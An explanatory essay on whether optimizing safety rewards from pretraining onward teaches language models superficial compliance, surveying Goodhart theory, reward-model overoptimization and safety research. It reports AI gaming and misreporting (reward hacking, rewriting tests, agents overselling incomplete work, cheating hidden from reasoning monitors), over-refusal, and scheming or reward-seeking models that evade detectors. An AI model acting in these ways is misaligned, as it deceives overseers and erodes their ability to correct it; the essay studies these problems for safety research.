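# Safety rewards at every stage of training: does constant optimization teach models to satisfy the measure instead of being safe?

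## The objection, the reply and the terms they use

Large language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and developers train them in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, developers adjust the model's internal weights so that it gets better at predicting each next token in an enormous body of text, most of it written by humans. A pretrained model will continue almost any document with more of the same, whether it is a chemistry lecture or a racist tirade. Developers then turn the model into an assistant or an agent through post-training. They fine-tune it on examples of good answers and then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and an update to the weights makes high-scoring answers more likely.

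Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* that most systems in use get their safety behaviour in post-training. Some researchers now want to use a safety signal from pretraining onward. This signal is a measurement of safety, usually made by another model, and it is sometimes wrong. A model that trains on it for longer may become safer, or may only become better at whatever the measurement rewards.

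### How developers build a safety signal

A safety classifier is a model that labels text as safe or unsafe. Developers build one by collecting texts, labelling each, and training a model to reproduce the labels, which can come from another model instead of people. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, a paper from Meta's FAIR laboratory, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) asked a large language model eight times whether each passage was safe. They kept only the passages on which all eight verdicts agreed and trained a much smaller model on 3,192 of them, with a reward of 1 for a verdict that matched the label and 0 for one that did not. The average reward on this task levelled off at 0.94 after about a hundred training steps, so roughly six verdicts in a hundred still missed the label. These were easy passages, because requiring unanimity had removed the doubtful ones, so the figure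 doesn't show how well the smaller model judges borderline text.

A safety reward model scores how safe an output is, and training uses that score as the reward. Developers commonly build one from comparisons. A labeller marks the safer of two answers to the same prompt, and developers train the reward model until it tends to score that answer higher. Constitutional AI is Anthropic's method of training a model against a list of written principles. In its original version, a language model made the comparisons for harmlessness and people supplied the labels for helpfulness, according to Rohan Subramani's summary in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026). A classifier can do the same job if its verdict, or its average verdict over several tries, is used as the score.

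A safety reward is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developer wants. Errors can enter in the instructions to the labeller, in the labels, and when a second model learns to imitate the labels.

### Where the signal enters training

Developers can apply the safety signal to the training data alone. A classifier identifies unsafe documents, developers remove them or have a language model rewrite them, and the new model learns to predict the resulting text as usual. Sam and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, use this method to rewrite harmful passages with an explanation of why the behaviour is dangerous. They also turn the worst passages into requests followed by refusals, and flag some of the unsafe material with a special marker. No safety score is attached to anything the new model itself writes.

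A judge can also rank several finished answers to the same prompt. The update then makes the best answer more likely and the worst less likely. The answers may come from the model in training, another model or a human author.

The signal can instead reward the model's own attempts. In this case, researchers call the model in training the policy, meaning a distribution over possible outputs, and each sampled output a rollout. The policy produces rollouts, the reward model scores them, and the update shifts the policy towards those that scored highly. The next batch of rollouts then comes from the shifted policy.

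This last arrangement creates a feedback loop that work on the data does not. Suppose a classifier wrongly passes one document in fifty. If it only filters the training text, the policy may learn something bad from those documents, but it can't increase their number. If the same classifier rewards rollouts, a policy that happens on a kind of answer the classifier wrongly approves gets rewarded for it, produces more of that kind, and gets rewarded again. Ranking falls somewhere between the two, depending on how many of the candidates come from the policy.

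The route and the stage can vary independently. Constitutional AI has the model revise its own bad answers, trains it on the revisions and then rewards its rollouts, all in post-training. Tan and colleagues use all three routes during pretraining, with one system that rewrites passages, ranks candidate continuations and rewards the policy's rollouts when they win the comparison. "Safety from the start" can therefore mean cleaner training data or a very long run of reinforcement learning, and an argument against long reinforcement learning may apply only weakly to cleaning the data.

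### Optimizing a measure

Goodhart's law holds that a measure that becomes a target tends to stop being a good measure. Suppose a helpline manager notices that callers who get good help hang up quickly, so she starts paying bonuses for short calls. Service improves at first because staff stop rambling. Then they discover that they can shorten calls even more by transferring difficult callers or cutting them off. The average call keeps getting shorter, but angry people call back. Call length was a fair indicator of good help only while staff had no other reason to shorten calls.

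Optimization pressure is how strongly and for how long training pushes towards a higher proxy score. On the helpline, it would be the size of the bonus and the number of months it has been offered. Overoptimization begins when the score keeps rising but what the developer wanted no longer rises with it. Finding that point requires a held-out judge, which is a second measure not used in training. A survey of callers would work for the helpline, provided that no bonus depended on it.

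Researchers usually measure how far training has moved a policy by KL divergence. For each output sampled from the trained policy, they calculate how many times likelier it has become than it was under the starting policy, then average the logarithms of those ratios. The result is zero if nothing has changed. If training only removed the worse-scoring half of the policy's outputs, every remaining output would become twice as likely, and the divergence would be the logarithm of two, or one bit. Keeping only the best output in a thousand would give a divergence of about ten bits. Developers often subtract a multiple of the divergence from the reward to discourage the policy from moving far from its starting point. KL divergence measures only the size of the change, so a policy that has moved ten bits may have become safer or may be exploiting a flaw in the reward model.

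### The two arguments in steps

The case against applying a safety signal at every stage runs like this:

1. Every safety measure has flaws, so it gives good scores to some outputs that are unsafe.
2. Training that raises the score makes those misjudged outputs more likely too, because the update depends on the score alone.
3. Each further stage that uses the signal prolongs the search, so the policy comes upon more of the flaws and settles into them more firmly.
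4. The model therefore learns to look safe, and the failures left in it are the ones that the measure cannot detect.

Superficial compliance is behaviour that satisfies the safety signal without the safety that the signal was meant to measure. It does not require an intention to deceive. A policy that refuses every prompt containing the word "kill" may satisfy a crude classifier, but it will also turn away someone who asks how to kill a frozen computer process. Declining harmless requests like this one is called over-refusal.

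Defenders of early safety training can answer in three steps:

1. Late safety training uses the same kind of flawed measure, a judge or reward model that learned from imperfect labels.
2. Its effects are thin. It changes surface behaviour and leaves most of what pretraining laid down in place, so that a clever prompt or a little further training can undo it.
3. Postponing the safety signal therefore avoids none of the flaws, and adds fragility to them.

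The two arguments seldom appear together in print. Critics of optimizing on safety signals mostly write about whether to do it at all, or about training on a model's private reasoning. The teams who want safety earlier, meanwhile, argue against the habit of leaving it until last. Subramani comes closest to covering both sides, but he asks which proxies belong in training, and the choice between early and late is at most part of that question.

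Both arguments have weaknesses. The objection's third premise rests on the assumption that more stages mean more search, which is plausible if every stage rewards rollouts with the same judge, but much less so if the early stages only filter or rewrite documents. Longer training also does not always mean more pressure, since many steps under a heavy KL penalty may move a policy less than a few steps without one. The reply's conclusion is stronger than its premises support. Two training runs can use the same flawed judge and still differ in how many of its flaws the policy has had time to encounter, so "avoids none of the flaws" holds only if short, late training is already long enough for the policy to encounter them. Evidence that late training is thin also does not by itself show that early training is thicker.

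### Two senses of "exploitable"

Much of the confusion arises because critics and defenders use "exploitable" differently. Critics who call a safety signal exploitable mean that during training the policy can drift into outputs that score well on the measure but are bad. When defenders say that late safety training is exploitable, they mean that a user's adversarial prompt or later training may undo the resulting behaviour. Even benign fine-tuning may undo it, which is further training on harmless data, such as school mathematics, with no aim of changing the model's safety.

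A model can exploit its safety measure, or it can lose its safe behaviour in later training, and either failure can occur without the other. For example, a policy might learn to write dangerous instructions in a bland register that its judge scores as safe. Further training on mathematics may never remove that habit, so the behaviour is durable even though it exploits the measure. Training with a good judge might give another policy a real disposition to refuse dangerous requests, which it then loses after a few hours of fine-tuning.

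The two faults also require different tests. Researchers can detect exploitation of the measure by comparing the training score with a held-out judge's score. They can test durability by attacking the model or training it further, then counting how often it complies with harmful requests. Evidence that early safety training survives fine-tuning shows durability, but it doesn't address a critic's worry about the measure. It might even add to that worry, since durable training would preserve any bad habits the model learned along with the good ones.

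### Critics of training on misbehaviour signals

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, takes the most sweeping position. He objects to optimization pressure even against detectors that look only at a model's outputs. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, he calls reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard post-training method in which people's ratings of answers train the reward model, uniquely terrible. As Subramani summarises the argument, such training solves some problems but also rewards bad behaviour that looks good, so the remaining problems become harder to notice and therefore harder to work on. Wentworth would instead understand a model's internal concepts well enough to write the desired goal into them directly, without relying mainly on a reward signal. Subramani doubts that anyone can do this, and adds that a model might not keep the goal as its weights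 continue to change.

Wentworth's objection also applies to late safety training, because RLHF is late safety training. If he is right, the practice that the early-safety teams want to improve on is already as bad as the one they propose, and his argument supports the first premise of their reply. A critic who wants to use his argument against early training alone has to add the claim that the amount of optimization matters.

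In *AGI Ruin* (2022), published on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, Eliezer Yudkowsky applies the objection to detectors of a model's thoughts. He argues that optimizing against a detector of unaligned thoughts produces partly more aligned thoughts and partly unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. He writes that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability". He does not call the difficulties of alignment impossible in principle, and says the situation would be different with a century of work and unlimited retries. In his view, they are lethal because the first critical attempt has to succeed, and a method that makes its own failures harder to detect is poorly suited to a first attempt.

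The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), draws a different line from Wentworth. He says developers may train on a model's final output, but never on the method by which the model reached it or on the tools they use to inspect that method, because they rely on those tools to detect misbehavior. OpenAI's Baker, Huizinga and colleagues gave this fear some experimental support. They penalized signs of cheating in a model's written reasoning and found that the model could keep cheating without showing it there. But a safety classifier that reads only outputs does not break Mowshowitz's rule at any stage of training. Of these three critics, only Wentworth makes an argument that applies to ordinary safety rewards.

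Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that there is no clean alternative, because all model training applies optimization pressure to some proxy for desired behaviour. By convention, this is considered fine for a model's behaviour but bad for its written reasoning. Nanda sees no fundamental reason to rule it out for a model's internals too, and says the answer depends on facts that nobody has yet established. Subramani, who quotes him at length, concludes that the real choice is which proxies to train on. He also concedes that Wentworth is not being inconsistent, since Wentworth holds every proxy to the same standard. Another researcher, Bronson Schoen, replied to Nanda that the convention has a rationale, because somebody has to keep at least one detector out of training as a check.

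Subramani is tentatively in favour. His main evidence is that training on proxies seems to have worked so far, since current models are helpful, honest and harmless in most contexts. He grants important exceptions, such as agents that oversell incomplete work, play down problems or cheat on tasks. These faults look much like what the objection predicts, which is bad work that makes a good impression. But people did notice them. Unlike Wentworth, he expects that the damage from imperfect proxies will stay mostly detectable with other proxies, and so mostly fixable.

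### Byrnes and Subramani on repeated correction

The closest thing to a direct argument about repeated safety training concerns a system that does not exist yet. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher trained as a physicist, argues in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* that an artificial superintelligence would by default lie, cheat and steal whenever doing so benefited it, with callous indifference to whether anyone lives or dies. One route he describes is continual learning, in which a model keeps updating its weights as it works out new fields of knowledge for itself. Such learning needs an objective to steer it. The longer it continues, the larger the share of the model's training that comes from that objective, and the more diluted the niceness from the original training becomes.

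Subramani proposed interspersing character training, which trains a model towards a written description of the traits it should have, throughout the training process. He argued that people keep learning all their lives but interpret new experience through the values they already hold. He added that much of what they learn is how to pursue goals they set to serve those values, and that their values often become stronger along the way.

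Byrnes raised three objections. The character training he had in mind places a statement such as "I will be honest" before the model's text and relies on honest text being the likely continuation. This works because people who write such statements mostly go on to write honestly. If everyone on the internet who promised honesty had then immediately lied, the same procedure would teach lying. So the further the weights drift from their pretraining state, the less reason there is to expect the method to work. One could instead use a judge whose weights never change, but strong optimization against it would likely end with the policy finding inputs that fool it. Weak optimization, as enforced by a KL penalty, would eventually fail because the policy would have drifted too far for slight corrections to bring it back.

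The choice between strong and weak correction involves both senses of "exploitable". Strong correction leads the policy to exploit the measure, while weak correction produces behaviour that later training undoes.

Subramani called these serious concerns and answered that drift and regular correction "could be a stable long-term cycle" that never strays far from alignment. He thought this more likely with several strong, dissimilar proxies, such as the fixed judge combined with the model's own responses when it can see the written description, and with corrections chosen because there is some reason to expect them to generalize. This is a conjecture, which he presents with only moderate optimism. For the cycle to hold, each round of correction has to remove at least as much drift as the interval before it added. The judge's errors must also not accumulate from one round to the next, but with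 a fixed judge they might well do so, because the same flaw would reward the same bad outputs every time. Using dissimilar judges is a sensible response to that danger, to the extent that their errors differ.

Byrnes's first objection applies poorly to pretraining, because he worries about a model moving away from human text, and pretraining moves a model towards it. His dilemma about the fixed judge applies fairly well, since it concerns any policy that one judge corrects for a long time.

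### Why two research teams want safety earlier

Tan and colleagues at Meta start from the premise that the patterns a model learns in pretraining largely determine what it can later do. Developers nevertheless give no guidance on safety at that stage and add it afterwards, when, the team argues, it "may already be too late". The team also thinks that deleting unsafe documents is not enough, because a model that never meets unsafe text gets no practice in steering away from it, and users will eventually supply some. Their remedy uses an existing post-trained model to judge and rewrite text for the new one. That judge is typically the product of an earlier round of training, so any flaws left by its own safety training can pass into the next model's pretraining.

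Sam and colleagues base their argument on durability, citing findings that post-training often affects only the first few tokens of a response and that adversarial prompts or benign fine-tuning easily bypass its effects. A later essay, *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, states a similar aim for character training, which is to make the assistant's character much harder to override, even for someone who fine-tunes the weights directly. The Carnegie Mellon team is less certain than the Meta team that earlier is always better, and treats the starting point as something to test. They write that safety training may be superficial if it comes too late, but that starting too early may harm capabilities or over-regularize the model, constraining it before it has learned the basic structure of language. The risk of starting too early is separate from Goodhart's law, because it would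 exist even if the measure of safety were flawless.

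## Theory: when more optimization against a flawed measure does harm

Critics of using a safety signal at every stage of training predict that the score will eventually keep rising without the model becoming safer. When this will happen, or whether it will happen in a given training run, can't be predicted from Goodhart's law alone. Mathematical models give more definite answers, and some support using the signal throughout training because, under certain assumptions, a flawed measure remains useful however strongly the model is optimized against it.

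### Four ways for a measure to fail

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms that people group under the name Goodhart's law. *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) both summarise their classification.

Regressional Goodhart arises whenever the proxy and the goal correlate imperfectly. Suppose a developer samples many answers to a question about overdoses and keeps the one that the reward model scores as safest. That answer is probably safer than average, but the reward model has probably also overestimated its safety. *Embedded Agency* treats this as the easiest kind of Goodhart to correct, since anyone who knows how noisy the score is can discount it.

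In extremal Goodhart, optimization pushes the policy out of the range where the correlation held. For example, a classifier trained on ordinary prose may associate disclaimers with safe text. If its training data never included a page of synthesis instructions inside eight pages of disclaimers, it may score such a document as very safe. This failure is harder to anticipate because the measure can work well for a long time and then fail abruptly.

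Causal Goodhart occurs when the proxy correlates with the goal but does not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a reward model may learn to favour length, and training against that reward model then produces longer answers that are no better. The safety counterpart would be a model that adds "consult a doctor" to dangerous dosing advice because careful writers often use the phrase.

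Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent that works to game the measure, such as a model that recognises safety tests and behaves well only in them. Gao and colleagues did not expect their experiments to capture this, because their models were too weak for such strategies. They warned that the patterns they had measured might no longer hold once models became capable of them.

Longer training affects the four kinds of error differently. Regressional error grows smoothly as selection increases, while extremal error may not appear until the policy has moved far from its starting point. Adversarial error depends on what the model can do, so it is unlikely early in pretraining and a more serious problem late in post-training.

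### When half of every gain is real

An output's score is U = V + X, where V is its true safety and X is the judge's error. If V and X are independent and follow the same normal distribution (bell curve) with mean zero, they contribute equally to the score on average. Outputs that score 4, for example, average 2 points of safety and 2 of error. On average, half of any gain in score is therefore a real gain in safety, however strongly outputs are selected for high scores.

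If a judge's error has the same variance as true safety, a developer who keeps the best-scoring output in a thousand would get one that is, on average, about 2.3 standard deviations safer than a typical output. Selecting on true safety would have given 3.2. In general, the share of the measured gain that is real is var(V) / (var(V) + var(X)), where V is true safety and X is the judge's error. If the error's variance is three times that of safety, a quarter of the measured gain is still real.

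In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) find only a very weak Goodhart effect when the error is normally distributed. In this model, the critics are right that the judge is flawed but wrong in their conclusion, because more optimization against it always produces a safer policy, though never one as safe as its score indicates.

### Error with heavy tails

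The result changes if the error's distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of exceeding a given value shrinks more slowly than exponentially as the value grows. On a bell curve, a value ten standard deviations above the mean is practically impossible, but if the chance of exceeding t is 1/t³, one value in a thousand exceeds ten.

When two independent heavy-tailed quantities add up to something very large, most likely one of them is enormous and the other is ordinary. So if safety and error had equally heavy tails, about half of the very highest-scoring outputs would be extraordinarily safe, and the rest would be ordinary outputs that the judge had greatly overrated. If only the error has a heavy tail, nearly all of them are overrated. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if safety and error are independent and the error has a sufficiently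 heavier tail, then as the required score rises, the average safety of the outputs that reach it falls back to what it was before any selection. They call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", where "catastrophic" means that the whole gain disappears, though the policy need not end up worse than it started.

According to El-Mhamdi and Hoang, if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the score and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. The two findings are compatible, because mild selection can improve safety and stronger selection can then undo that improvement, with safety falling as the score rises.

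A KL penalty does not necessarily help. Suppose that scores under the starting policy exceed t with probability 1/t³, so that one output in a billion scores above 1,000. A policy that produces such outputs 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before has an average score at least 10 points higher, yet its KL divergence from the starting policy is only about a fifth of a bit. If it instead produces outputs that score above a million once in every hundred thousand answers, the average still rises by at least 10 points and the divergence falls below a two-thousandth of a bit. If scores were normally distributed, a divergence of a fifth of a bit could raise the average by only about half a standard deviation. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that, under a heavy-tailed reward, some policies reach an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy.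 These policies are hardly any safer, because nearly all of their outputs are the same as before.

Reinforcement learning may not find those policies, and Kwa and colleagues think it probably wouldn't under an ordinary KL penalty. They are more worried about developers who hold the divergence at a fixed target. Once the score is high, the easiest way to raise it further without increasing the divergence is to make the rare exploits more extreme and let the quality of the other answers slip.

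They also prove that if safety and error are independent, both have light tails, and safety has no upper limit, then loosening the KL penalty makes the policy safer without bound. So the heaviness of the error's tails matters more than the error's typical size.

### Evidence on real reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences that a chat model had generated. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, apart from an ambiguous result for Starling on random tokens. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores, using a method that attackers use to find jailbreaks. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence they found 1% of the time would have diverged from the chat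 model by about 13 nats (19 bits) and gained less than 0.03 points of reward, which is very little for such a large change.

This is fair evidence that the tails of those two models are light, but the search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. Light tails are also not enough to rule out harm unless error and value are independent. Gao and colleagues had already measured a fall in true quality as optimization continued, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence between error and value explains the fall.

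They give a small example of how a judge with unbiased, light-tailed errors can still fail if those errors depend on the output's true safety. Let safety follow a standard normal distribution. The judge scores outputs more than one standard deviation from the mean exactly right, but adds normal error with a standard deviation of 2 to the middling outputs in between. An output with a true safety of 6 occurs about once in a billion. A middling output with an error of 5 or more is far more common, so almost everything that scores above 6 is middling. As the score threshold for selecting outputs rises, the gain in safety disappears.

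A safety classifier that returns a probability between 0 and 1 cannot produce the arbitrarily high scores in the heavy-tail theorem, and Kwa and colleagues list bounded rewards among the ways to prevent that failure. But the classifier can still be wrong and give a dangerous answer a score of 0.99.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, draw a much more pessimistic conclusion from the tail results. They distinguish a benign regime, in which optimization stays useful, a weak one, in which it becomes useless, and a strong one, in which it does harm. The regime depends mainly on how thick the tail of the discrepancy is compared with that of the goal. Nobody can write the goal down mathematically, so nobody can make that comparison or locate the breaking point in advance. They therefore consider the strong regime a plausible default for general-purpose AI and call for a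 limit on optimization, for example by stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin. They also warn that training in stages with different objectives blends goals that partly conflict, which makes guarantees harder to establish.

They argue convincingly that the breaking point is unknown in advance. But they also call the strong regime the default, which goes further than the theorems, since those cover particular families of distributions. They add that complex human preferences leave many dimensions in which the discrepancy can grow. This is a reasonable argument that the strong regime is likely, but it isn't proof, and the little direct measurement available suggests lighter tails.

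### Objectives that leave something out

A judge can also fail because it measures only part of what people value, even if it measures that part accurately. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world where people value several attributes but resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another. A robot in this world optimizes a proxy that includes only some of those attributes.

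Their example is a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but put only revenue and engagement in the proxy. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100, and no attribute can fall below zero. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each.

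| State | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Halfway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The true total rises at first, because revenue and engagement were scarce, and then falls below its starting value while the proxy keeps rising. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this kind of optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. They also give the exact condition under which the damage has no limit. Roughly, any large enough change to the world must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The result holds for any optimization algorithm.

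In safety training, the omitted attribute might be usefulness to people with harmless questions. If the signal counts only dangerous answers, it does not reward that usefulness, and the model comes to refuse too often. But the theorem applies only where the attributes compete. Learning to refuse to explain nerve agents has little effect on a model's ability to write good code, so a signal that rewards this refusal could be optimized for a long time with little harm. The attributes do compete on ambiguous medical questions, where a refusal also denies help to people who ask for harmless reasons.

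The paper then considers a human who replaces the proxy at regular intervals. This doesn't help against a worst-case robot, which might ruin an omitted attribute at once for a tiny gain, so the best policy is to switch it off immediately. The result is better if the robot wastes nothing, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only to raise one in the proxy. The human then picks the attributes that currently add the most value per unit of resource, lets the robot improve them a little, and picks again. Each round improves the true outcome as long as the robot moves slowly compared with the updates. In the example above, the human would have the robot raise revenue and engagement while they are scarce and stop it at 5 each, where the total is 20. If the robot can also hold the omitted attributes constant during each round, the process converges on the best possible state.

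A developer who uses the same classifier at every stage recreates the fixed proxy in that model. One who revises the classifier between stages comes closer to the interactive version. Defenders of early safety training can use this as an argument, but it holds only if someone notices which attributes the current signal is eroding before the policy has changed much.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) builds on the same framework and finds conditions under which disastrous proxies exist even when the agent cares about every attribute that people value. It also gives an example, in a one-dimensional world, of a proxy that is highest in the state people value least. Optimizing this proxy weakly gives erratic results, and optimizing it strongly leads to that worst state. These results prove that such proxies can exist, but not how often a developer would train one by accident.

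### Why stopping early can help

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, tested how often optimizing a proxy reward eventually lowers the true reward. They used small artificial worlds, such as grids, trees and random networks, with up to 512 states. In each world they drew two random reward functions, treated one as the true reward, and mixed the two in different proportions to make proxies of varying accuracy. They then optimized each proxy harder and harder. Across 30,400 data points, the true reward first rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases.

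Their explanation is geometric. Each policy corresponds to a point that records how often it takes each action in each state, and the possible points fill a solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in that space. Suppose the true reward points north in a walled field and the proxy points northeast. Someone who walks northeast improves both. If she reaches a wall that runs east-southeast and follows it, each metre still takes her 0.38 metres towards the northeast, but it also takes her 0.38 metres south. The proxy keeps improving, though more slowly, while the true reward declines.

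This suggests a stopping rule. Each new wall reduces the proxy reward gained per unit of distance, so a slowing gain is a warning. A developer who knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ should stop when this gain drops below sin(θ) times its unobstructed rate. In the field example, θ is 45 degrees and the threshold is 0.71 times the unobstructed rate, so the developer should stop at the wall.

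The rule prevented every fall in the true reward in the experiments. It also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any true reward within the angle could start to fall. The rule needs a trustworthy bound on θ, and may give no protection if the proxy is worse than the developer believes. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle with a more expensive measure of the true reward, such as expert judgement.

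None of their environments contained a language model, but the geometry gives another reason not to assume that longer training does more harm. The danger depends on how far the policy has moved and what its latest changes achieved.

### Whether the pressure lasts

The objection also depends on a reward continuing to change the model for as long as it stays in place. With a pass/fail classifier, this is often false. In a common form of reinforcement learning for language models, the model produces a group of rollouts for the same prompt, say eight, and the training procedure subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward. Rollouts above the average become more likely, and those below it become less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every difference is zero, so the safety reward provides no gradient for changing the weights. Alibaba's Qwen team removed such groups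 from training.

If each rollout passes independently with probability p, the chance of a uniform group is p^8 + (1 − p)^8.

| Pass rate | Chance that the group gives no gradient |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% |
| 0.9 | 43% |
| 0.99 | 92% |
| 0.999 | 99% |

The safety reward therefore has less effect on training as the policy learns to satisfy it. With groups of eight and a pass rate of 0.99, only about one group in twelve contains a failure and so provides any training signal. Some implementations also divide by the group's standard deviation, which gives a lone failure a large weight but makes no difference in groups without one. When every output in a group passes, the reward doesn't further reinforce those the classifier passed wrongly, but nothing corrects them either.

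A graded score, unlike a pass/fail one, can still differ among answers that are all good. If a reward model scores eight good answers between 0.991 and 0.994, dividing by the standard deviation makes those tiny differences count as much as large ones. The differences are also likely to be mostly error. By this point the answers vary little in true safety, so var(V) has shrunk while var(X) may not have, and the share of any further gain that reflects real safety approaches zero. The critics' argument therefore fits long training on a graded reward model much better than long training on a pass/fail classifier.

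Training can keep pushing a policy to evade even a pass/fail classifier if another reward encourages the outputs that the classifier rejects. Suppose a coding agent earns 1 point for getting its tests to pass by a shortcut, such as rewriting the tests, while honest attempts earn 0.6 on average because they sometimes fail. The safety classifier deducts 1 point when it flags a shortcut, leaving 0. If it flags nine shortcuts in ten, they average only 0.1, so training favours honest work at first. But a variant that the classifier misses still earns 1 point, more than the honest average, so training will reinforce it whenever the policy happens to sample it.

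If honest work earned as much reward as the shortcut, evasion would bring no advantage and the policy could stabilize. While the shortcut earns more, the task reward keeps producing attempts at it, the groups stay mixed, and every round gives the policy another chance to find a behavior that earns both the task reward and the safety reward. The experiment by Baker and colleagues on penalizing signs of cheating had this conflict, since the task still rewarded the cheating itself.

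How long a safety reward is applied matters much less than this conflict. A safety classifier could score every batch throughout training but stop changing the policy early on. A short final phase of agent training could apply pressure at every step if the quickest way to finish a task is one the classifier marks as unsafe. New stages can also restart the pressure by teaching skills or introducing prompts that lower the pass rate. In pretraining, the conflict comes from the prediction objective, because a model that learns to continue unsafe documents will produce text that a safety reward penalizes. Filtering or rewriting those documents, as the Carnegie Mellon and Meta teams do, removes much of that conflict.

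### What a model with a high score has learned

A policy that passes the safety classifier 99% of the time may have become safe. It may instead have learned habits that the classifier rewards, such as avoiding certain words and adding certain caveats. Or it may have learned to pursue the score itself, and behave safely where it predicts that safe behaviour will score well. All three can look the same on the training prompts.

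*Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, analyses the third possibility. It uses the term for models that aim to do well under selection, or aim at something closely connected with that. One kind seeks high reward in the current episode, the stretch of activity that shares a reward. Another seeks reinforcement for each individual action. An influence-seeker wants to keep its influence over how the deployed system behaves, and would give up reward to do so.

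One argument that training might produce such motives is that a single, simple goal that applies in every context may be reinforced in more situations than a collection of local habits. A schemer, which pursues good scores only as a means to some long-term end, also has a single goal, but it needs extra reasoning about when to stop cooperating. That reasoning is never needed during training, so it might fade. Redwood Research nonetheless considers it far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise. It also distinguishes them from models that have learned crude tricks, such as hard-coding the answers to faulty tests. It suspects these models are less dangerous because they are less ambitious and depend more on familiar circumstances.

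This argument gives reasons both for and against starting safety rewards early in training, though both are conjecture. A safety score in every stage and every kind of task would make "do what scores well" a useful strategy in more contexts. But a model has to understand something about its own training before it can pursue a score, and a model early in pretraining presumably doesn't. Early pressure therefore seems more likely to instil habits, good or bad, while late pressure gives a capable model more opportunity to learn score-seeking.

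Redwood Research expects ordinary reward-seekers to be noticeable at first. Developers could keep some high-quality oversight signals out of training and use them to look for reward hacking, or honestly offer a model control over its own reward in an isolated container and see what it does. If developers then train against these signs, they may get a reward-seeker that distrusts the offer, or an influence-seeker that is harder to detect. Avoiding this is fairly simple technically, but a developer in a race may have to choose between deploying a visibly misaligned model, training the model until the evidence disappears, and falling behind.

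### Testing with a detector instead of training on it

Matt MacDermott's *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* gives a numerical argument for keeping a detector out of training. Suppose that developers have a list of training ideas, 10% of which produce an aligned model. They also have a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. Any misaligned model that fails the test would pass after a small change to its weights.

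If the developers train one model per idea and test each at the end, then out of a hundred models, ten are aligned and nine of those pass. The other ninety are misaligned, and nine of those pass too. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned. On average, the developers must train five or six models to get one that passes.

Now suppose they add a penalty for failing the test to the training objective. Nearly every model will pass, because the misaligned ones can make the small change, and the chance that a passing model is aligned stays near 10%. MacDermott admits that this half is intuition, not mathematics, since nobody can be sure which path training would take. He compares it to trying to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Someone who stops passers-by and asks them to translate a sentence will probably find one, but if he advertises the sentence and the prize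 on a poster, the money will go to the first person with a translation app.

He also considers a case much less favourable to his proposal, in which only 1% of ideas give an aligned model and aligned models are just twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones. Selecting a model that passes then raises the chance that it is aligned to about 2%. Testing helps only if some ideas give aligned models and those models pass more often than misaligned ones. A commenter objected that the ideas are probably not independent. Alignment may be easy, so that most of them work, or hard, so that almost none do and repeated testing is of little use.

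The reply *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* raises a deeper objection, which supports early safety training. The odds that a passing model is aligned equal the odds before the test multiplied by how many times more likely aligned models are to pass than misaligned ones. In MacDermott's case that is 1:9 multiplied by 9, or even odds. Training on the test may reduce the multiplier to 1, but it may also change the odds before the test. If early training on the proxy raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, developers would be better off than with MacDermott's 50%, even if the final test were useless. If it raised the share only to 20%, they would be worse off.

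The reply suggests why early training might do this. Values may be easier to shape before they become fixed, and a weak model may be unable to fake a test that a strong one could. The effect also depends on the rest of the training objective. If that objective gives misaligned models that fail the test 10 units more reward than misaligned models that pass it, a safety incentive of 1 unit changes little. If it rewards both almost equally, the same incentive can turn detectable misalignment into undetectable misalignment. So MacDermott's figure of 10% is not a general law, but the higher figure the defenders need is equally hypothetical until someone measures it.

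The same arithmetic shows the value of several held-out judges. Two tests as good as MacDermott's, with independent errors, would multiply the odds by 81 and raise the chance of alignment from 10% to 90%. Two classifiers trained on the same labels would raise it far less, since a model that gets past one will probably get past the other. A safety programme that covers every stage leaves fewer independent judges if it uses the same labels or parent model to filter the data, reward the rollouts and grade the result.

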